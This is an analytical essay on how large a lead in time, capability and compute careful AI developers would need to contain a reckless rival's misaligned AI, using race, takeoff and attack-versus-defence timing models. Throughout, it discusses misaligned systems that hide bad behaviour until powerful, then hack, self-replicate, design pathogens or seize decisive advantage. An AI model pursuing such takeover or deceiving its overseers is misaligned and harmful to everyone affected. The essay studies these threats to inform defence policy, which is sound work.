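# How large a lead careful AI developers would need to contain a reckless developer's AI

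## The problem of a careful leader and a reckless follower

Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent people. Some are more careful about safety than others. If one of them produces a dangerous system, the best defence may be the safe systems its more careful competitors already have. Whether that defence works depends a good deal on how far ahead those competitors are.

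Suppose a careful company has an AI system in January that can do the work of a first-rate research institute, and the company has good grounds for believing, correctly, that the system does what the company and its users intend. A rival is six months behind and will switch on an equally powerful system in July. The rival has skipped most of the safety work, and its system will pursue goals nobody intended. That system could break into computers, steal money, copy itself onto rented machines and perhaps design a pathogen. Between January and July, the careful company can use its own system to, for example, repair vulnerable software, detect new pathogens early, or gather evidence that would persuade a government to shut down the rival's project. Are six months enough? If not, would two years be enough, or does the careful company need another kind of advantage, such as ten times as many chips?

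Much AI policy depends on whether safe AI can hold off dangerous AI. If it can, the world has less need of a global pause in AI development, which would be very hard to negotiate. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* (2025) gives this as a main reason for studying the question. If it cannot, a careful company's lead protects nobody, and somebody has to stop the reckless project before it produces a dangerous AI.

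### Alignment, and why a developer might skip it

An AI system is aligned when it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, and misaligned otherwise. A misaligned system may be extremely good at its work but pursue a different goal. This can happen because developers adjust billions of numbers until a system's behaviour scores well in training, instead of writing its goals in code. They then have to infer from the outside what goals it has learned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes scientific understanding of the goals that the most advanced systems develop in training as "extremely limited".

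Watching how an AI system behaves is of limited help in making it safe. A developer who sees bad behaviour can penalise it, but the penalty may teach the system to behave badly only when nobody can catch or stop it. Holden Karnofsky, who has written on AI strategy and now works at Anthropic, calls this the King Lear problem. It is hard to tell how people will treat you once they have power over you if you have only seen them without it. He expects that making a system safe enough to sell could take much less work than making it safe enough to trust with real power. So a reckless developer need not be malicious. It may have an ethics board, a testing team and a product that behaves well until it is powerful enough to gain more by behaving badly.

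Competition discourages developers from doing the extra work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) described a simple model in which several teams race to build the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Each team's performance is its capability minus a penalty for the precautions it takes, and the team with the best performance wins. If all the teams are equally capable, the team that takes the fewest precautions wins, and the only stable outcome is that no team takes any. The pressure eases as differences in capability grow, because a team well in front can take some precautions without losing its place. In the model, the pressure increases with more competitors and with better information about who is ahead. The model leaves out customers, regulators and conscience, which also influence real companies, but it illustrates how a large lead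 makes the leader more willing to be careful, as well as giving it more time.

A milder version of this has already happened. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, and dropped what many people had read as a promise to pause unilaterally if its systems became too dangerous. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause by one developer as an opportunity rather than a warning. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. One reader of Karnofsky's post objected that caution depends on how a developer acts, so a "cautious" company that matches a reckless rival's speed has stopped being cautious. The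 objection seems right, so a careful developer here must be one whose best systems really are aligned and which will accept delay to make them so.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that an American effort to reach AGI before China could start a race to the bottom on safety. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

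### Takeoff and recursive self-improvement

Six months could be a trivial head start or an enormous one. It depends on how much AI changes in six months, and that could itself change, because AI research is intellectual work and AI systems can do more and more of it. When a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements, researchers speak of recursive self-improvement. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A takeoff that lasts days to months is fast and one that lasts years is slow. (Bostrom drew the lines elsewhere. He kept "fast" for minutes, hours or days and "slow" for decades or centuries, and called everything between them moderate.)

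Bostrom wrote the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As long as people do the designing, optimization power grows slowly. At some point, which Bostrom called the crossover, the system contributes more of this effort than people do. From then on, each gain in its intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain.

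Bostrom gave a worked example. Suppose that steady human effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months, and that the system gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, so that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. At the crossover, the system adds as much effort as the humans do. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, later ones are faster still, and capability grows a thousandfold in about 18 months. This result depends almost entirely on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stayed constant, a system that supplied all the effort itself would grow exponentially, which is fast but has no sudden blow-up. If it rose in proportion to intelligence because the easy improvements had run out, effort and recalcitrance would rise together and capability would grow linearly. Bostrom thought an explosive takeoff was more likely, but he offered these curves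 only as illustrations and conceded that nobody knew how recalcitrance would behave around human level. Twelve years later, Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of the feedback are arguably visible in the large part that AI coding agents now play in AI engineering. That is evidence that the feedback loop exists, but it doesn't settle how strong the loop will become.

### Decisive strategic advantage

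A fast takeoff worries people mainly because it could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate everybody else if it chose to. If the reckless developer's misaligned system gains that advantage, nobody can contain it. If the careful developer gains it first, it can easily contain the rival's AI by halting the project, though this raises separate worries about who should hold such power.

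It is less clear that the careful developer needs a decisive advantage, or could get one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that very advanced AI might well give a decisive advantage over an opponent with today's AI without giving one over an opponent whose AI is only slightly behind. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a related point in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject. He wrote that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. A reader replied that a project need not outproduce the world to dominate it, since a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough.

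Both sides of that exchange are somewhat encouraging for containment. The careful developer has to outmatch only one system, not the whole world, and most of the world would have reason to help. And if a small lead is too little for the careful developer to dominate, it should also be too little for the misaligned system, at least where defenders are already in place and attacking is not much easier than defending.

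### What counts as containment

Containment here means preventing the reckless developer's system from causing a catastrophe. Karnofsky uses the word both for stopping incautious developers from deploying misaligned systems and for stopping misaligned systems that are already running from doing catastrophic harm. Readers of Grace's discussion had also noticed this difference. One of them, Sebastian Hagen, remarked that a powerful safe AI could either sabotage a dangerous project or contain the AI it produced, and that with a large enough head start in hardware it could wait until that AI was released to act.

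Complete prevention has the strictest deadline. With the January company and the July rival, somebody has to find the rival's project and stop it permanently, by law, agreement or force, before July, so any abilities the careful company's AI gains later won't help.

The defenders have more time if they only need to survive, even with damage. The misaligned system starts running in July, but it may need weeks or months to gather money, machines and helpers before it can do the most damage, and the defenders can keep building their defences during that time. They may lose power grids, a great deal of money and even many lives, and still count as having contained the system if civilisation recovers and people stay in charge. However, their defences must keep working for as long as the system or any copy of it survives.

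The defenders might also be able to bargain with a misaligned system. If it expects to lose a fight, or to win only at great risk, it might settle for a share of resources and leave people alone. This requires defenses strong enough to make an attack a bad bet, even if some holes remain, and both sides need some reason to expect the other to keep its word. If the system keeps improving faster than the defenders do, it may no longer accept the terms it agreed to, so a bargain contains it only while the balance of strength lasts.

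A cyberattack that sets the reckless developer back six weeks does not count as success, because it only postpones the problem. Shutting down the copies of its AI in one data centre achieves little if others are running elsewhere. And if the careful developer's own AI defeats the rival's but turns out to be misaligned, people still lose to an AI.

### Where the question came from

To judge whether a single project would come to dominate the world, Bostrom in 2014 compared the frontrunner's lead with the duration of the takeoff. If the takeoff is much shorter than the lead, the first project finishes before the second begins, and if it is much longer, several projects go through it at the same time. To estimate realistic leads, he looked at six technologies over which the superpowers competed in the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb, satellites and intercontinental missiles. The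 gaps between the leader and the nearest follower were roughly 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months. By his definitions, these gaps are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

A lead shorter than the takeoff can still be decisive, as Bostrom showed with a second example. In it, the takeoff lasts twelve months, nine to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader finishes in month 12. The follower, which started in month 6, does not reach the crossover until month 15. For the three months in between, the leader has a superintelligence and the follower has a system that people are still improving mostly by hand.

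The leader in this example never stops to check whether its system is aligned. If it paused at the crossover for four months of safety work, it would finish in month 16, when the follower is one month past its own crossover and two months from finishing. If it paused for six months, both would finish at the same time. Bostrom's comparison can therefore show whether some project will get far ahead, but not, by itself, whether a careful one will.

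Later writers relaxed the assumption that a single project would undergo an intelligence explosion alone. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, reported that people often dismissed this scenario as very unrealistic, and argued that a gradual takeoff would not rule out a dominant leader. Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that in many scenarios even powerful and well-meaning AGIs would fail to protect the world from bad ones.

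Karnofsky, also in 2022, emphasised the risk of being too cautious, as part of what he called the deployment problem. A developer close to building very powerful AI may cause a catastrophe by rushing, but if it moves slowly, a less careful developer may cause one instead. He compared this to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could endanger all the racers. Careful developers have to stay ahead without setting off a mine themselves. Dropping out does not help, because reckless developers would then end up with the stronger systems. He thinks the danger would remain even if a safe system took only about 10 per cent more effort to build than a dangerous one, because there could be many developers and just one that skipped the extra work could cause a catastrophe.

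Karnofsky considered what a careful company should do if it expects to build transformative AI within a year and has between six months and two years before anyone else is likely to deploy comparable AI. The company starts with alignment research, tight security against theft, and deals with competitors that reduce the pressure to race. Once it can trust its systems, it deploys them quickly and widely to find and patch security holes, watch for dangerous projects elsewhere, and speed up research on the next generation of aligned systems. If these measures seem likely to fail, governments might have to suppress dangerous projects through threats, cyberattacks or military force.

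In this plan, the careful side may be able to renew its lead while using it, because safe systems attract customers and money and help build better safe systems. Karnofsky hopes that at any given moment the cautious developers together will have enough power to contain the incautious ones. He did not work out how much power that would take, and the lead of six months to two years was a premise of the story rather than an estimate of what would be enough.

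Estimating the lead required involves six quantities. The time lead (L) is how long the reckless developer needs to reach the careful developer's current capability. Takeoff speed determines how large a capability gap that lead provides. The safety delay (S) is the time the careful developer spends making a capable system safe enough to rely on. The attack time (A) is how long a misaligned system, once capable enough, needs to prepare and carry out a catastrophic attack. The defence time (D) is how long aligned systems and the people using them need to put an adequate defence in place. The sixth quantity is relative resources, especially each side's share of the world's AI computing power.

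## Time, capability and computing power as measures of a lead

A developer can lead its rivals in time, capability or computing power. These leads often occur together, but a developer can be three months ahead of a rival and 1.8 times as capable while having fewer chips.

The time lead (L) is how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's present capability. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on the follower's future progress. Researchers usually measure how long ago the leader passed the follower's present level, which is easier. The two numbers are equal if both developers improve at the same steady pace.

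The capability gap is how much more capable the leader's system is at a given moment. Measuring it requires a scale, since "twice as capable" has no obvious meaning. One common scale is effective compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer can get a better system by increasing either one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the term software efficiency because better software reaches the same capability with less computing. A developer that uses 2.5 times as many operations as last year, with software that is four times as efficient, has increased its effective compute tenfold.

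A side's compute share is the fraction of the world's AI computing power it controls. AI chips differ a lot, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. The conversion divides a chip's peak operations per second by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. The result is a rough guide, because a chip's real speed also depends on how quickly its memory supplies data.

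A developer can lead in time and computing power without keeping a lead in capability. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training it took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 six and a half months later, at the end of January 2026. It scored about the same on Epoch's general index of capability, with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training computation. The most capable models are also not always the ones that took the most computing power. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that according to Sam McCandlish of Anthropic, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

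A developer with more chips than it needs for training can use the extra chips to run more experiments and catch up, or to run more copies of a slightly weaker system.

### Converting months into capability

If effective compute multiplies by m every year, and both developers keep to that rate, a lead of L years gives a capability ratio G of

G = m^L

The same formula gives the time lead if somebody knows the ratio: L = log G ÷ log m.

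If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a three-month lead gives the leader's system 10^0.25, or about 1.8, times the effective compute of the follower's. If AI research speeds up until each year brings ten years of progress at the old rate, effective compute grows by a factor of 10^10 a year, and the same three months gives a ratio of 10^2.5, or about 316.

| Time lead | Ratio at tenfold a year | Ratio at twice that speed | Ratio at ten times that speed |
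|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 3.2 | 316 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 10 | 100,000 |
| 1 year | 10 | 100 | 10 billion |

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner is probably unrealistic, since progress at that speed would probably run into some limit within a year. The ratios also measure only effective compute. A system with 316 times the effective compute of another might find ten times as many security holes, or all of them, but it will not find 316 times as many.

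Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) converts a lead in time into a lead in capability. It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a skilled person would take. Mozilla fitted curves to the data and found that open models, which anyone can download, were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length that closed models could handle was doubling every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is therefore 0.8 of a doubling, which means the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could.

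In the same data, the task length for open models was doubling every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would reach the level closed models had already reached in about 3.1 months, which is the time lead as defined here. The backward-looking lag was 4.4 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but this is a long extrapolation, and Epoch AI's estimates give it little support. Epoch AI earlier put the average lag of open models at three months, and its later estimate, for the period since January 2026, is four.

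The best score on Epoch AI's index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. A one-month lead in 2026 therefore equals almost twice as many index points as a one-month lead in 2023.

### How large the leads are now

The best-measured lead is that of closed models over open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and a developer that publishes them lets anybody run the model and change it. The comparison is useful because outsiders can test open-weight models freely and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Publishing weights does not, however, make a developer reckless in the sense used here.

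In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each major open-weight model's score on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached at the start of September, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

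The gap for Kimi was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew to 93 because no better open-weight model came out in the next 29 days. This kind of lag grows by a day each day until the follower releases a better model, so averages are more informative than single readings. Epoch AI's average of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of about 2.2 in four months.

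The lead is larger in cybersecurity, which matters more for containment than most skills. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model for this work, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2 and for DeepSeek V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure is weak evidence that the gap has widened again.

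Anthropic has tried to use such a lead for defence. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, and gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build such attacks too, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. The paper's authors work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. The five months is the time between the two models crossing a rough threshold, and it doesn't imply that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview.

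The leading closed developers are closer to one another. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156.2, all released between February and April 2026. At the rate given above, about two points a month, the whole spread is roughly a month and a half. The margins of error are several points wide and overlap, so the scores can't reliably show which company was ahead. Anthropic also had Mythos Preview at the time, which it did not sell generally. If the careful developer and the reckless one are both among these three companies, the lead could be only weeks.

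The gap in computing power between the United States and China is much bigger than the gap between their models. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 per cent. It also cites a suggestion from RAND, an American research institute, that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated in November, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Horinger is one of the largest AI sites in China, but Epoch estimates that it has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

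China's own chip production will not close this gap soon. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, will fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplied together, these advantages mean Nvidia would produce about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and still about 100 times as much in 2028.

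However, Chinese companies can also rent computing power from cloud companies. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that American rules set no cap on how much a customer may rent remotely, and that nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much Chinese firms rent. Shares based on chip ownership therefore understate what Chinese developers can use, by an unknown amount.

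RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year while the United States kept its large lead in chips. The prediction about models was a little early, going by Kimi's position in December 2026. Yet China has perhaps a fifth of America's computing power and is only about three months behind in downloadable models. This may be partly because followers can copy, which makes a lead in capability harder to keep than a lead in chips.

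National totals are also a poor guide to how two particular developers compare. A careful developer and a reckless one may both be American, and each has only part of its country's chips.

### What the measurements miss

Public scores cover only the models that developers have let other people test. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included three internal models, from August, September and November, none of which had been on sale. 机器之心 reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. OpenAI's published figures also include an unreleased model from November. A follower that looks three months behind in public may be further behind if the leader keeps its best systems private for longer than the follower does. But a reckless developer could also hide a system much better than anything it sells, and the careful developers would then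 overestimate their lead.

An average lead across skills can hide a much smaller lead in a dangerous one. Open-weight models lagged by about three or four months in general and six or seven in cybersecurity, but the lag could be close to zero in some other field. A misaligned system planning an attack would choose the field where it was strongest. For containment, a careful developer therefore needs to know its smallest lead in any dangerous skill, but nobody has measured the lead in all of these skills.

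The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, eight of them private. Open models were eight to ten months behind on the private benchmarks and four to six months behind on the public ones. One likely reason is that developers can train towards a test whose questions they have seen. Raschka's estimate of three months and Epoch's of four may therefore be too low, to the extent that their indexes rely on public tests.

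Benchmarks can also make a large lead look small once models get nearly everything right. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in 2020. GPT-4 had reached 86.4 per cent by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent. GPT-4.1 is less than four points ahead of GPT-4 on MMLU, but about 12 points ahead of the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests of different difficulty. That is about one and a half times the present gap between open and closed models.

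### The exchange over perplexity

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public about whether one number could serve as a common scale. Language models go through two main training stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of documents. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving mathematics problems and writing computer programs, and the training rewards its successes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next fragment a one-in-three chance has a perplexity of 3, and lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

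*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes perplexity as a way to compare developers and as a basis for shared safety standards. Perplexity saturates more slowly than a test with right and wrong answers, and it tracks something general. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores back to GPT-3.5, and the loss fell from about 0.99 for that model to about 0.76. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the company's models began to solve open mathematical problems at that lower level. Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The Rupture Brief also reports that on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI,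 wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, and that this had significantly hurt its competitive position.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December and offered to work on shared measures. But his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists his figures comparing loss with Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4o and o1, two OpenAI models, had the same loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a distinctly lower loss than o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score (137 against 149), so perplexity would wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

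Perplexity can greatly understate a lead. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observed that the loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Those models are 28 points apart on Epoch's index. Measured by perplexity, a developer that had made no progress since early 2023 would have looked nearly level with OpenAI at the end of 2025.

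Perplexity captures a good part of progress, but it seems to miss roughly half of the improvement in open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight models that had the same perplexity but were released at different times. Their capability still rose about 52 per cent as fast as that of the best open-weight models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to closed models.

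Changes in the rate of progress are a further difficulty. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This is seven times as fast, so a difference in loss that once took seven years to open up now takes one. Epoch's index shows its main acceleration two years earlier, around when reinforcement learning became important. These two reasonable scales give different dates and sizes for the acceleration, so they would give different values of m in the formula above.

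Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so nobody can compare OpenAI's 0.76 directly with a figure from Anthropic. This seems the easiest problem to fix. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test data, and they support the proposal on balance. They worry more that developers would game the measure. A very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, and a developer could hide its progress with subtler versions of the same trick. They also warn that a company under such a limit could keep discovering better training methods without using them. Tests of its models could not reveal the lead these methods gave it, and if it then broke the agreement, it would catch up or pull ahead very quickly.

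Even an accurate shared scale would not show exactly which abilities a system has at a given level, which is what people most want to know. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A careful developer might know exactly how far ahead it was on the scale and still not know whether its rival's next system could design a pathogen.

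### Which measure matters for which kind of containment

Time matters most for preventing the dangerous system from being built, because nobody can hurry investigators, officials and courts much. A capability ratio of 316 is of limited use if it comes with only three months to pass a law, although a better system might produce more convincing evidence. Computing power matters here because a project that depends on other companies for chips or cloud services is easier to stop than one that owns everything it needs.

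If the defenders have to survive an attack, their lead in the particular skill the attack relies on becomes more important. Defenders who can find every flaw the attacker can, and find it first, are much safer than defenders who are ahead only on average. They also need enough chips to run their systems at scale, because they may have to check millions of programs while the attacker looks for one they missed. At equal capability and efficiency, ten times the computing power runs ten times as many copies. The attacker's computing power includes everything the misaligned system can use, even machines it rents or breaks into, so it could be much more than its developer owned. Time still matters for anything physical, such as making vaccines or replacing equipment.

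A bargain depends on what each side could do to the other now and in the near future, which depends mostly on capability and computing power. Having reached the same level six months earlier gives a side no advantage in itself if the other has since caught up. Both sides also have to reach similar estimates of their relative strength. Secret models make that harder, and a misaligned system that underestimates the defenders may attack when settling would have been better for it.

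## The condition for a defence to be ready in time

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model to work out whether one AI system's attack will come before another's defence is ready. They designed it to study whether the future will belong to a single superintelligence or to several. In its basic version, the leading system attacks and the follower defends. If the leader defends and the follower attacks instead, the model gives a condition for containment.

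### The Lag-Attack-Defence model

The model has two AGIs that can plan strategically and are inclined to seek power. Each goes through a takeoff, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define as the period from when the AGI comes into existence to when it is free to pursue its goals and capable of planning and carrying out an attack or a defence. An attack is any action that permanently disempowers an opponent with no defence in place.

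Four lengths of time decide the outcome. The takeoff time, T, is the same for both AGIs. The lag is how much later the second AGI begins its takeoff, and it equals the time lead, L, as long as both develop at the same pace. The attack time, A, and the defence time, D, both run from the end of takeoff. If the first AGI begins its takeoff at time zero, it can attack at T + A at the earliest. The second begins at L and has its defence ready at L + T + D. The first AGI therefore wins if

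T + A < L + T + D

T appears on both sides and cancels out, which leaves

A < L + D

The follower is at a disadvantage because it has to make up its lag as well as prepare a defence. If defence takes longer than attack, the first AGI wins however short the lag is. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the first AGI strikes before the follower has finished its takeoff. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine somebody who is fairly sure that the lag will be months, that attack and defence will each take days, and that defence will take about half as long as attack. In their example, each of the six possible orderings of lag, attack time and defence time has a probability. The four orderings in which the first AGI is certain to win add up to 92 per cent, so its chance of winning is at least that high.

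They also calculate the chance directly by treating each quantity as normally distributed. The table gives their two examples, with means and standard deviations in unspecified units of time.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Probability that the first AGI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | close to 1 |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | about 0.003 |

On average, the attack comes 57 units before the defence would be ready in the first example and 12 units after it is ready in the second. The uncertainties combine to a standard deviation of about 4.4, so in the second example the attacker wins only if the times turn out nearly three standard deviations better for it than expected. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein chose these numbers to show how the calculation works, not as estimates. They argue, provisionally, that defence will probably take longer than attack and that the lag will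 probably be longer than the attack time.

### Reversing the roles

In the containment case, the careful developer's system arrives first and defends, and the reckless developer's misaligned system arrives second and attacks. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also derive the condition for this case, in a version of the model where either AGI may attack or defend. If we leave out T, the follower can attack at L + A and the leader's defence is ready at D, so the attack succeeds if L + A < D.

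Their model has no safety delay. Both AGIs start preparing as soon as their takeoff ends, whereas a careful developer first has to make sure that it can trust its system. Adding the safety delay, S, means that the defence is ready at S + D. The reckless developer skips this step, so its system can still strike at L + A. Containment then requires S + D < L + A, or

L > S + D − A

The clock starts when the careful developer's system becomes capable enough to be useful for defence, and L is the lead at that moment.

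Suppose the defence takes nine months to prepare and the attack takes two. Without a safety delay, the careful developer needs a lead of more than seven months. A four-month safety delay raises this to more than eleven. The careful company from the first section had its system in January and a rival six months behind, so its defence would be late with or without the delay. The rival's system would start running in July and attack in September, but the defence would not be ready until October, or the following February with the safety delay. If the reckless developer were only as far behind as the best open-weight models are now, the defence would be four to eight months late.

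Eleven months is also too short a lead to aim for, because nobody will know S, D and A exactly. Suppose the values used above are only averages, with standard deviations of two months for S, three for D and one for A, and that the errors are independent. A lead of eleven months would then give the defenders an even chance of being ready in time. They would need nearly sixteen months for a 90 per cent chance.

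Shortening the defence work by a month helps as much as an extra month of lead, and so does making the attack take a month longer. Starting on defences early therefore helps. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that human engineers could find and patch security holes before the AGIs arrive, perhaps with the help of weaker AI. Shortening the safety work by a month has the same effect in the formula, but it may leave the careful developer with a misaligned AI of its own, and then the formula no longer applies.

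Another of their proposals is to limit the resources available to every AGI, which would lengthen attack and defence but leave the lag unchanged. In their example, A is 100, D is 50 and L is 51, so the leading attacker just wins. If scarcity makes attack and defence each take 50 per cent longer, A becomes 150 and D becomes 75, and the defender is ready first. But the proposal can backfire when the defender leads. If D is nine months and A is two, the same scarcity raises D to 13.5 and A to 3, so the lead required, before any safety delay, rises from 7 months to 10.5. When defence is slower than attack, limits on chips help containment mainly if they affect the reckless developer more than the careful one.

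L also depends on what the leader does. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and makes most of its progress by copying. If the leader stops improving its system, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements, but in the example with the four-month safety delay, a six-month lead is too short and a twelve-month lead is just enough. A careful developer might therefore do better to stop at the first system that is good enough for defence, if that system can complete the defence without further improvement.

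### When no lead is needed, and when no lead is enough

If A is greater than S + D, the required lead is negative. Suppose a misaligned system must spend a year building factories and robots before it can do catastrophic damage. The defenders need four months of safety work and five months to learn to find and shut down such projects. The required lead is then 4 + 5 − 12, or minus three months, so the careful developer can be almost three months behind the reckless one and still be ready in time.

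At the other extreme, suppose that the attack is an engineered pathogen that takes two months, and that the only adequate defence is to refit most of the world's buildings with air filters, which takes ten years. With the same four months of safety work, the careful developer needs a lead of more than 122 months. The longest gap among the six superpower technologies that Bostrom looked at was 60 months. No realistic lead would be enough, so the careful side would have to find a quicker defence, slow the attack or stop the reckless project.

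Stopping the project in time requires L to be greater than S plus the time needed to find and stop it. The attack time no longer helps, because the deadline is the system's first day. If finding and stopping the project takes three months and the safety delay is four, a lead of just over seven months is enough. People could also do some of this work without waiting for a trustworthy AI. If governments act quickly, prevention can therefore be feasible with a shorter lead than defence, even though its deadline is earlier.

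Gan arrives at a similar condition for an agreement between two countries to pause AI development. If the follower secretly breaks the agreement, the leader has to detect the breach and respond before the follower catches up. The time available shrinks during the pause because both sides keep adding chips. In Gan's example, it falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors who need ten months to discover a secret project would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

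### Many attacks and partial defences

The model allows for one attack, but a misaligned system could try several kinds, each with its own attack and defence times. If the defenders work on all of them at once, the required lead is S plus the largest value of D − A. Suppose a cyberattack takes one month and defending against it takes six, while an attack with pathogens takes six months and defending against it takes 24. D − A is then five months for the cyberattack and 18 for the pathogens. With a safety delay of four months, the developer needs a lead of 22 months, but it would calculate nine if it considered only cyberattacks.

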